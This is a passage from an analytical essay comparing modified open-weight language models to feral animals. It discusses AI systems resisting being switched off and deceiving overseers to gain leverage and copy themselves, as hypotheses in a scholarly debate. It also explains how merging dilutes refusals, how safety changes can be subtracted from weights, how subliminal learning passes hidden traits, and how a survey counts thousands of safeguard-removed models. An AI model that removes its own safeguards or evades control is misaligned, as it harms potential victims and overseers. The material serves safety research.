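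Ritch does not go as far as calling these eight tags wrong, but the difference between a base parent and a post-trained one matters for safety research. A derivative of the base model never had the post-trained model's refusals, so a researcher who trusted the tag would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed them. Two of the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested appear to have the same history. Researchers who want to know what a derivative has lost should check its ancestry before comparing its behaviour with the listed parent's.

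### What a merge does to the weights

Ritch also notes that the ancestry of language models isn't really a tree, because merging resembles hybridization. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis for this reason.

Suppose three of a base model's weights are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. One person trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the first weight. Another trains the original model on medical text, which changes the second. A third person then averages the weights of the two modified models.

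| Model | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusing model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Medical model | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two | 1.2 | 2.05 | 3.0 |

The merged model contains half of each change. In practice, training changes many weights at once, but the arithmetic is the same for each.

It also works in reverse. The first weight of the merged model is 0.2 above the base, half of the refusing model's 0.4, so the refusing model must have contributed half of the mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir do this for about half a million weights at once. They look for the shares βᵢ that best satisfy

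y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

where y is the sample of weights from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the base model and xᵢ the sample from each possible parent. For one published merge, their estimates were within 0.011 of the shares that its maker had reported. Subtracting the base model is essential. The parents are so similar overall that their raw weights hardly distinguish them, while the changes made by separate training runs usually differ a good deal.

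Animals and plants inherit whole copies of genes, so a variant can pass through many generations intact. Weedy rice in Southeast Asia could therefore acquire the wild version of *sh4* from wild relatives and keep it. Merging models is closer to blending inheritance, the nineteenth-century idea that offspring have a mixture of their parents' traits. One of Darwin's critics objected that blending would soon dilute any useful new trait until selection could no longer favour it. The objection fails for animals and plants because genes don't blend, but it applies to merges. If someone averages the refusing model with another derivative that lacks its change, half of the change remains. A second such merge leaves a quarter, and a third merge leaves an eighth.

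Introgression is therefore a poor guide to how long a trait lasts when models are merged repeatedly. A wild gene can enter a feral population at a frequency of 5 percent and still work fully in the animals that carry it, so selection can act on it. When a parent model has a 5 percent share in a merge, every copy of the new model gets the same weak version of the parent's trait.

### Refusals when one parent lacks them

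Halving a change in the weights doesn't necessarily halve the number of refusals it produces, so researchers have to test merged models to see how often they refuse. In an early paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" (2024), Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a case where merging in an unsafe model did not make the merged model unsafe. They made two fine-tunes of Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to grade how harmful a medical request is on a scale from 0 to 3, and it almost never refused anything. The other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal shares. They also repeated the experiment with a refusing parent trained on 9,000 examples instead of about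 262,000.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Refusing parent | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Average of the two | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| Refusing parent, 9,000 examples | 77.0% | 69.1% | 0.4% |
| Average with that parent | 58.8% | 81.9% | 10.5% |

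The merged model kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all ability to grade harm. Random guessing among the four grades would be right about 25 percent of the time. Three other, more elaborate merging methods gave similar results, producing models that refused 81 to 85 percent of harmful requests.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. Training on refusals had moved the weights four to five times as far as training on grading, and in a nearly unrelated direction, so averaging kept a large change from refusal training and a small one from grading training. The repeat with 9,000 examples partly supports this explanation. With smaller changes from refusal training, the merged models refused less, and one of the more elaborate merging methods produced a model that refused only 29 percent of harmful requests. But the ability to grade harm hardly recovered, so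 size can't be the whole explanation. The refusing parent trained on fewer examples was also weaker before merging.

The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills. Its grading parent had learned to answer every request with a grade, which is quite different from learning to explain how to make a weapon. A parent trained hard on harmful answers might have larger changes, and by the same reasoning these could overwhelm the other parent's refusals.

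#### Merging a model with its own ancestor

If the developer has published a post-trained model's base model, people can also merge the two, much as breeders sometimes cross a domestic animal with its wild ancestor.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, giving the base model between 10 and 90 percent of the mixture. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. One would expect this pattern if post-training had mostly changed how the model uses its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

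The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and any mixture must be at least as safe as the base model. This doesn't follow, because a mixture's behaviour need not lie between that of its parents, even though each of its weights does. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had, much as California's hybrid radish has heavier fruits than either of its parents. A base model is awkward to use as an assistant, so a mixture that follows instructions well and refuses little could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either parent, even if it scored no worse than the base model on a test of toxic text.

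#### Putting refusals back

The same arithmetic can restore safety behaviour. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the post-trained model leaves the changes that post-training made. Someone can then add a share of those changes to a specialised derivative. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) reports that this mixing made specialist models safer while preserving their usefulness. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only selected layers, leaving the rest of the fine-tuning unchanged.

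*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a narrower transfer, writing the parent's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned derivative. Earlier work had found this direction in a model's internal state, where it is closely tied to refusing, and had shown that removing it from the weights stops the model from refusing. The proposal resembles Han and Takahashi's repair adapter, which had mixed results.

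These repairs all need a related model that still refuses harmful requests, and the original model can serve as one. They also depend on someone wanting to make them. The merging survey points out that a person can subtract the safety changes as easily as add them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuned and merged models contain weights from their parents. Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which is called distillation when the aim is to copy the other model's abilities. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the new model, the "student", can learn more than what is in the text, an effect they named subliminal learning.

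*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal, and also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. Asking students directly for their favourite animal can miss the preference, because many answer "Qwen", the name of the model, but still mention their teacher's animal elsewhere.

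#### Why a shared starting point helps

The original theory explains the effect by the shared starting model, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let θ be the starting weights. The teacher's training has changed them by a small amount δ, so its weights are θ + δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

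Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards that change whenever their outputs differ. This holds whether the inputs are about owls or numbers. The result no longer applies if the student starts from a different model, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and its weights play different roles.

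The argument covers one small step and shows only its direction, not whether the student moves far enough to start preferring owls. In the standard experiment, the student also learns from sampled numbers rather than the teacher's exact output, which makes the signal noisier.

#### How much depends on it

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition directly with small Pythia and OLMo models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and in those cases the median rise was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had started from different random weights and been trained on their pretraining text in a different order, only 19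 percent passed this test, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

The difference was smaller in OLMo. The share was 86 percent for the same model, with a median rise of 9.6 points, and 37 percent for models with different starting weights and pretraining text, with a rise of 2.5 points. Transfer through numbers thus does not require a shared starting model, although early experiments had suggested that it might. Without one, transfer is usually far weaker, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to need so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language.

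Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at about the same frequencies. These retained 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A teacher's slight preference for certain numbers can evidently pass on its preference for an animal, provided that the student links the two in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal state in a certain direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. Because part of the direction is specific to each model, it has less effect in a different one.

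Preferences transfer more easily between unrelated models when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers, even after researchers remove every mention of the topic. Feng and colleagues report that readers can often still find faint traces of the preference in such text, so the student may be learning from those traces in the ordinary way.

#### Adapters make the effect stronger

Another paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), argues that the effect arises only because researchers train adapters (LoRA is the usual design) rather than the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that adapters matter a great deal. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 percent of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter named it 87 percent of the time. But the effect does not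 require adapters, because training all the weights also passed on the preference when the researchers used much more data. Tang and colleagues observed the same in Pythia.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Llama's refusals remained intact after an adapter was trained on 100 harmless examples. But restricting training to an adapter also strengthens hidden transfer, which is a problem for anyone who relies on adapters to change a model gently. Most of the evidence for hidden transfer concerns favourite animals, however, and refusals or hostility may not pass on as easily.

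#### Kinship without descent

Introgression is a weaker comparison for subliminal learning than for merging, because genes physically pass between populations but none of the teacher's weights reach the student. The student's own weights change as it is trained on the teacher's output. The only real similarity is that both processes work best between close relatives.

The difference also affects what outsiders can detect. Ritch found that in four cases of ordinary distillation, the students' weights were as far from their teachers' as those of independent models are from each other. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, likewise separated true descendants from distilled models perfectly in their tests. This is useful for settling disputes about copying, but it doesn't reveal which model was the teacher. Comparing the models' answers may help, and Ritch recommends comparing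 both weights and answers. But by Ritch's answer-based measure, unrelated models from the same company were typically more alike than students and their teachers.

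## What do feral animals and modified models depend on?

Feral populations depend on their surroundings as well as on what they inherit. Many feral animals and plants use food, shelter or open ground that people provide, usually unintentionally. A population that relies on such a human-built niche can shrink quickly when people stop supplying it. Other feral populations, such as Australia's dingoes, do not need one. A modified model always needs people and machines, but removing one of its supports would not necessarily reduce the number of modified models in use.

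### Pigeons and the people who feed them

Street pigeons descend from domesticated rock pigeons. *Source Areas as a Key Factor Contributing to the Recovery Time* estimates that there are 165 to 330 million worldwide and lists the reasons they do well in cities: they can breed at six months old, nest all year round, find plenty of food, and have few predators.

Tang, Low and colleagues (2018), in *Human activities and landscape features interact to closely define the distribution*, counted pigeons at 400 sites across Singapore. They compared the counts with landscape type, number of residents, road density and about 7,000 reports to government agencies of people feeding pigeons. Feeding and high-rise buildings were the best predictors of high pigeon density, and the researchers saw no pigeons among dense trees. But the link with feeding is hard to interpret, because people feed pigeons where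 there are already pigeons, and residents probably report feeding more often where the birds are a nuisance.

A year-long experiment in Barcelona, reported in *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* (2016), is more convincing. Researchers tested whether a public information campaign could reduce feeding, and with it the number of birds. People gave the pigeons less food, and pigeon density fell by 40 percent in the two districts with the campaign but did not change in a third district used as a control. A closer analysis of one district attributed the decline mainly to the loss of food rather than to culling. The pigeons that remained were larger than before but in poorer condition.

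Some of the missing birds may have moved rather than died. When Zurich had fewer food scraps during the COVID-19 pandemic, a gamekeeper noticed that the city's pigeons had begun to look for food in the countryside, according to *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*.

The same paper reports that the Swiss city of Basel cut its pigeon population from about 20,000 to 10,000 in 50 months by banning feeding, educating residents and building pigeon lofts. The ban probably contributed little, since Swissinfo's *Coo d'état* dates it to July 2020, and in 2016 the Barcelona researchers were already calling Basel a classic example of public education. The police have issued only eight fines since the ban began, and the cantonal government admits that people still feed the birds very often. Basel's pigeons clearly depend on people for food, but getting thousands of residents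 to stop feeding them has been hard.

### Dogs, rubbish and new recruits

Free-ranging dogs also live mostly on what people leave behind. *Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* reports that in one rural area, 88 percent of what researchers saw dogs eat came from people, including kitchen scraps, dead livestock and human faeces. People deliberately fed the dogs only 13 percent of their diet, and the dogs found the rest themselves.

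The pandemic showed what can happen when this food runs short. De la Puente-León, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in feral dog populations during the COVID-19 pandemic in Arequipa, Peru*, surveyed caves on the edge of the city where feral dogs rest and raise pups. Before the pandemic, the dogs lived on household rubbish and on animals, dead or alive, from nearby smallholdings, where the pigs and chickens were fed restaurant and market scraps. The researchers had seven months of records when the lockdown of March 2020 closed the restaurants and markets, and they kept surveying for another 22 months.

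When the restrictions began, the number of caves with any sign of dogs, such as paw prints, fell by 42 percent, and the number where the surveyors saw dogs, alive or dead, fell by 76 percent. Farmers remembered more attacks on their animals at first and fewer later. One woman recalled neighbours fetching scraps from the market because the dogs had grown thin.

The researchers can't tell how many dogs starved and how many left for larger rubbish dumps. They also had no comparison site where life went on as normal, so something else may have contributed to the decline. Still, the timing and the farmers' accounts suggest that a shortage of food caused it.

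Feral dogs may need more from people than food. Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci (2016), in *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs*, cite an estimate that Italy had about 800,000 free-roaming dogs, of which only about a tenth were feral. The rest were strays or dogs whose owners let them wander. The researchers counted a dog as feral only if it consistently avoided people and nobody deliberately fed or sheltered it.

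Even these dogs don't seem to maintain their own numbers. In *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, Boitani and Ciucci (1995) reviewed the available research, including a three-year project in Abruzzo, Italy, and concluded that feral dogs are "not reproductively self-sustaining". Many pups die young, and the groups depend indirectly on people for food, space and other dogs that can join them.

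Ecologists call a population in which deaths outnumber births a sink. Suppose a group of 20 feral dogs loses 40 percent of its members each year and raises enough pups to replace 25 percent of the group. Three stray village dogs must join each year to keep the group at 20. If villagers kept all their dogs at home, the group would shrink by 15 percent a year and have about four members left after ten years, even with as much food as before.

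High pup mortality doesn't prove that a population is a sink. In *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016) followed 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal, India, and only about 19 percent reached breeding age. At roughly 0.7 surviving pups per litter, a female needs nearly three litters to replace herself and a mate, which a healthy dog can manage. These dogs feed on waste from the people living near them, but people also influenced 63 percent of the pup deaths.

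The evidence on recruits is also thin. Boitani and Ciucci asked for research over several generations and in other ecological conditions. Surveyors in Arequipa recorded 46 litters, only 8 of them in caves or right beside them. The other 38 were in the open or near houses, where the mothers probably had some contact with people. This is consistent with feral packs recruiting from a larger population of street dogs, but nobody tracked which pups later joined a pack.

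### Why the same species can depend on people in one place and not in another

In many towns, people put out food for colonies of street cats. Lord and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of all cats belong to populations that could not last without people. They cite a survey that used automatic cameras over 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. The cameras recorded cats only at farms still in use.

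In Australia, however, feral cats live on more than 99.8 percent of the land. The number living in natural environments depends on rainfall rather than on food from people. *Global Strategies for Population Management of Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports a range from 1.39 million in a drought to 5.56 million after extensive rain.

Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, uses cats to argue against Lord and colleagues' definition of "domestic", which rests on dependence on a human-made environment. Cats need people in Europe, but in Australia they have no competitors and find abundant prey. Under this definition, a cat population could therefore stop being domestic just by being shipped to another continent, without evolving. Whatever this means for the definition, the example shows that dependence is determined by both an animal and its surroundings,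 so studying the cat alone would not reveal it.

Crop weeds depend on people in a narrower way. Weedy rice no longer needs farmers to sow it, but it grows in ground they have cleared, ploughed and watered for the crop. In an abandoned field, other plants would probably soon crowd it out.

Dingoes need no such help. *Going Wild in the City* describes three stages, in which animals are first carefully kept, then roam freely, and finally live without any human input, and it treats dingoes as the clearest example of the last stage. Goats that sailors left on islands as a store of meat have also reached that stage, since they can live on whatever grows there. Most street pigeons and street dogs have stopped at the middle stage.

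Even this independence may be partly due to people. Spengler and Oliveira point out that feral horses live where large predators have been wiped out, and that goldfish released into a pond without pike would probably do well. Similarly, island goats survive without being fed, but they live where nothing hunts them because people brought them there.

### Infrastructure that people build but don't control

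Some scholars use "feral" for this relationship with human construction, whether or not anything was ever domesticated. *Feral Atlas* (Tsing, Deger and colleagues), an online collection of 79 reports by scientists, humanists and artists, uses the term for ecologies that human-built infrastructure has encouraged but that have developed and spread beyond human control.

The essay *Feral Atlas and the More-than-Human Anthropocene* includes the example of coffee rust, a fungus that attacks coffee plants. Planters neither bred the rust nor wanted it, but large plantations grow coffee alone and in full sun, which suits the fungus. It spreads from there to shady smallholdings that had previously escaped it, and once it arrives it is almost impossible to get rid of. The Feral Atlas collection also covers radioactive contamination, which reaches distant shoppers through the trade in wild blueberries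 from northern Ukraine.

Modified models fit part of this description. Companies built model hubs and graphics processors so that people could share and run models of all kinds, and this infrastructure also encourages the spread of models that no longer refuse harmful requests, though nobody designed it for that purpose. The part about control fits less well. Coffee rust can live on a smallholding that has no connection with the plantation, but a modified model never leaves the infrastructure, and the company that runs a hub can delete any file on its own servers.

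### What a modified model needs

Someone who wants to run a modified model on a laptop relies on other people's work. A laboratory first has to release a parent model, because pretraining a capable model costs far more than a hobbyist can spend. Someone then modifies the parent and uploads the result to a hub. Someone else, often a stranger, converts it into a compact format that ordinary computers can handle. The user still needs a program to run the file and a computer with enough memory.

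Most people's computers don't have enough memory to run the strongest models. After quantization to four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still takes up 1.4 terabytes. Anyone can download it, but running it at a useful speed requires owning or renting a rack of specialised hardware.

One person with the hardware and skills can run a model and let people who have neither send it requests. A model also depends on somebody wanting to use it.

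### A count of models with their safeguards removed

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attempts to map this chain for one kind of derivative, models deliberately altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold a project's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these into categories and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant.

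The remaining repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, 8,164 repackaged copies in compact formats, 547 merges, and 178 data sets for harmful training.

The people who modify models are mostly different from those who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original. Of these, 61 percent had published only one, and fewer than a quarter also repackaged models. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 percent of the copies. The largest takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about which models to convert. Another had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so models without safeguards were a small part of its output.

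10a Labs emphasise the mean of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are very unevenly distributed. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that account the mean falls to 1.9, and many originals presumably have no copies.

Businesses also take part. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a version without safeguards to use in its own service, and hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of that version.

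#### Models and the programs built on them

The researchers also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use these models or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37 percent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware.

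Applications don't seem to depend mainly on the supply of models, because the two didn't grow together. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool made the modification much easier, and about 338 a month after that. New applications had already risen from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with the rise accelerating from mid-2025.

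10a Labs links the earlier growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command and has its own library of ready-made models. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models powered 30 percent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's inclusion in Ollama's library. If this explanation is right, most programmers have little use for a model until someone repackages it so that it is easy to install.

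This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly timing. Programmers may have been building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, in part because AI had made programming faster. Barcelona's researchers could compare their result with a district that had no campaign, but this study doesn't include the equivalent, a count of applications built on ordinary open-weight models. It also takes time to turn a model into an application, so the jump in models at the end of 2025 may have led to applications that appeared too late to be counted.

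#### What the counts leave out

The search could find only models whose names or descriptions contained certain keywords, or whose uploaders were already known. It didn't cover the Chinese hub ModelScope or models that people share privately. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. 10a Labs cite two counts from 2025, of 8,608 and about 11,000 such models, which suggests how much the total depends on the method.

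The researchers counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. If three people converted the same model into the same format, that counted as three copies, although the second and third were of no extra use to anyone who had the first. The totals are therefore better for comparing one month with another than for judging how many different models exist.

The researchers also did not test whether the models behave as described. The study that counted 8,608 models did test this, and found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

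Repository counts are also a poor measure of use. GitHub users star projects to bookmark or recommend them, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. More than a third of those stars went to just 109 applications. Most of the others may have hardly any users besides their makers.

### If laboratories stopped releasing new models

Feral dog populations may need recruits to replace the dogs that die, but existing modified models would remain even if every laboratory kept its next model private. People could keep fine-tuning and merging them, so the number of derivatives would probably keep rising for some time.

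However, they would fall behind. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from about three months to about 15 after a year without new releases, though further training could reduce it. Many users would presumably move to closed models for demanding work. Those who wanted a model because it doesn't refuse would have more reason to stay, and an old model would keep any ability it had to write convincing fraudulent emails.

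The 10a Labs figures show how readily people switch to new parent models. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by the second quarter of 2025, then settled at a little under half. Most of these repositories used Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, since some of the most productive accounts still worked mainly with Western ones.

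This also means that no single laboratory is essential. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, people would probably use Meta's, Google's or Mistral's models, as they did before Qwen became popular. The supply of new parent models would end only if nearly all the developers stopped publishing weights, and they are in several countries and compete with one another.

### If the hubs closed

10a Labs argues that repackaging makes modified models durable, because copies in other accounts and formats survive when the original disappears. This may be true when a hub removes one account, but all 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face, because that is where the researchers looked. If Hugging Face closed, those copies would all go offline together. Some of the models are also in Ollama's library, which a different company runs, but the researchers didn't count how many.

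An event after the count could have served as a small test. The second-largest repackaging account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs maintain that copies persist elsewhere, but they don't describe a new search to check. It would be worth knowing how many of those models are still available in a compact format, and how long it took other people to replace the missing ones. (Whether removals can work at all is a larger question.)

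The 52 percent figure probably overstates how much users depend on the three accounts. Conversion software is free, and anyone who can follow instructions can convert a small model at home. The thousands of requests show that many people would rather ask somebody else to do it, so if the accounts suddenly stopped converting models, that would inconvenience them and perhaps reduce use temporarily. Losing an easy way to find and download models would be more serious, because it would affect everyone who can't or won't do the work themselves. Even then, most of the world's laptops could still run the files, and the copies already on them would remain.

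Closing the hubs would therefore have different effects on how many models people can easily get, how many they run and how many still exist. Weeds are a better comparison here than pigeons. A pigeon that can't find food leaves or dies, but the seeds of many weeds can lie in the soil for years and sprout when someone next ploughs the field. A model on a forgotten disk is dormant in much the same way, though unlike a seed it doesn't age.

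## Do modified models evolve, or do people still breed them?

One modified model on Hugging Face has 73 repackaged copies, and many others probably have none. In animals, biologists would call this a difference in reproductive success and look for its cause. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued over whether such differences among AI systems amount to natural selection or whether people are still breeding them. If people decide which models to copy, the models that spread will be the ones people want, for good or bad reasons. Once copying no longer depends on anyone's decision, the models best at spreading will become common, and people may not want them.

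### The argument from competition

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. Web browsers, for example, meet them. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and many websites no longer worked in it, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

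AI systems meet the conditions too. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones by adapting or imitating old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread most will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company is likely to keep an AI that has become part of its daily operations longer than one it can easily switch off, even if the one it can switch off is better. Competition between companies adds to the pressure, because an AI told never to break the law has fewer options than a rival's AI told not to get caught breaking it.

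Hendrycks argues that people under competitive pressure have little real choice about which AIs to build and keep. They select whatever keeps them in business, which is often not what they would prefer or what is safest. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection rather than artificial selection, even though people do the choosing.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and they imply only that a population will change, not which traits will become common. Selfishness will spread only if selfish variants leave more copies than other variants.

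### Domestication as an alternative

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals are copied and how far their success depends on their own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves but produce no new variants.

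Boudry and Friederich consider whether anyone directs the selection to be the most important dimension for AI. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but owners have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They can still be dangerous, just as some dogs have been bred to fight, because an army could select AI systems for killing.

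Under this test, most models that earlier sections called feral are still domesticated, because people still copy them even though their developers have lost control. For Boudry and Friederich, an AI goes feral only when it copies itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among such AIs could produce gravely dangerous systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

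They also dispute that competition must make a technology less safe. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Flying and nuclear power both became safer as their industries grew.

The comparison with airlines doesn't carry over well to open-weight models. Passengers prefer safe airlines because they would be on board in a crash. When someone uses a model without safeguards to write fraudulent emails, the victims are other people, so the user has no reason to prefer a safer model. Regulation and liability also helped make flying safer, but they are harder to apply to thousands of hobbyists than to a few airlines.

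### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. The abstract distinguishes a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

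Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a closed computer system. Parasites and deception appear there without anyone designing them. They also argue that some current AI research is moving in this direction, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have successors, so the machine automates breeding but still follows human criteria.

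#### The dispute over open weights

The April paper criticises Boudry and Friederich for assuming that someone has central control over copying. Open-weight models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones succeed. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," the paper concludes in a passage that Boudry quotes. Even if a company selects for docility, people who later copy or modify its model may select for attention-grabbing output or for skill at attacking computer systems.

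Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties and most dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices, often without much thought, and no central programme directed them. A criminal who selects a model for its skill at fraud is also a breeder, and the harm comes from what the criminal wants, much as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive. Boudry adds that breeders with different tastes will probably select for different traits, so models are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

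#### Whether breeding for intelligence is different

The April paper's other main objection is that breeders and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders have selected for traits that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. The researchers therefore want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control, which nobody has over a published model.

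The account of animal breeding is doubtful, because tameness was probably among the first traits that people selected, and it makes an animal much easier to control. The concern about AI doesn't depend on the history of livestock, though. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while people give language models access to email, software and money. Chess therefore shows that an ability can grow without a wish to escape, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a more general system makes a mistake.

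#### The July exchange

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal by its appearance, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems that deceive people gain leverage over them, and might use it to acquire the ability to copy themselves and pass on variations. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

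Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. Boudry also warns that excessive caution can do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring because the markings work, but misleading a user does not cause a language model to be copied more.

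Müller and his co-authors seem to have the stronger argument about testing. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests. Breeders faced the same problem, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But thousands of people can download a flawed model in a day, whereas a bad potato variety takes years to multiply.

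The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and expects that some will eventually get loose by accident or through malice. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon this could happen. Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they acknowledge that this ability did not evolve.

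### Applying the conditions to open-weight models

Neither side of this exchange offers data on who copies open-weight models or why. Lewontin's conditions are a reasonable starting point, but someone has to check whether each population meets them. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a mathematical study of small models, Dalla Riva (2026) likewise derives the effects of selection between models only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

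Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which separates two reasons why a population's average can change:

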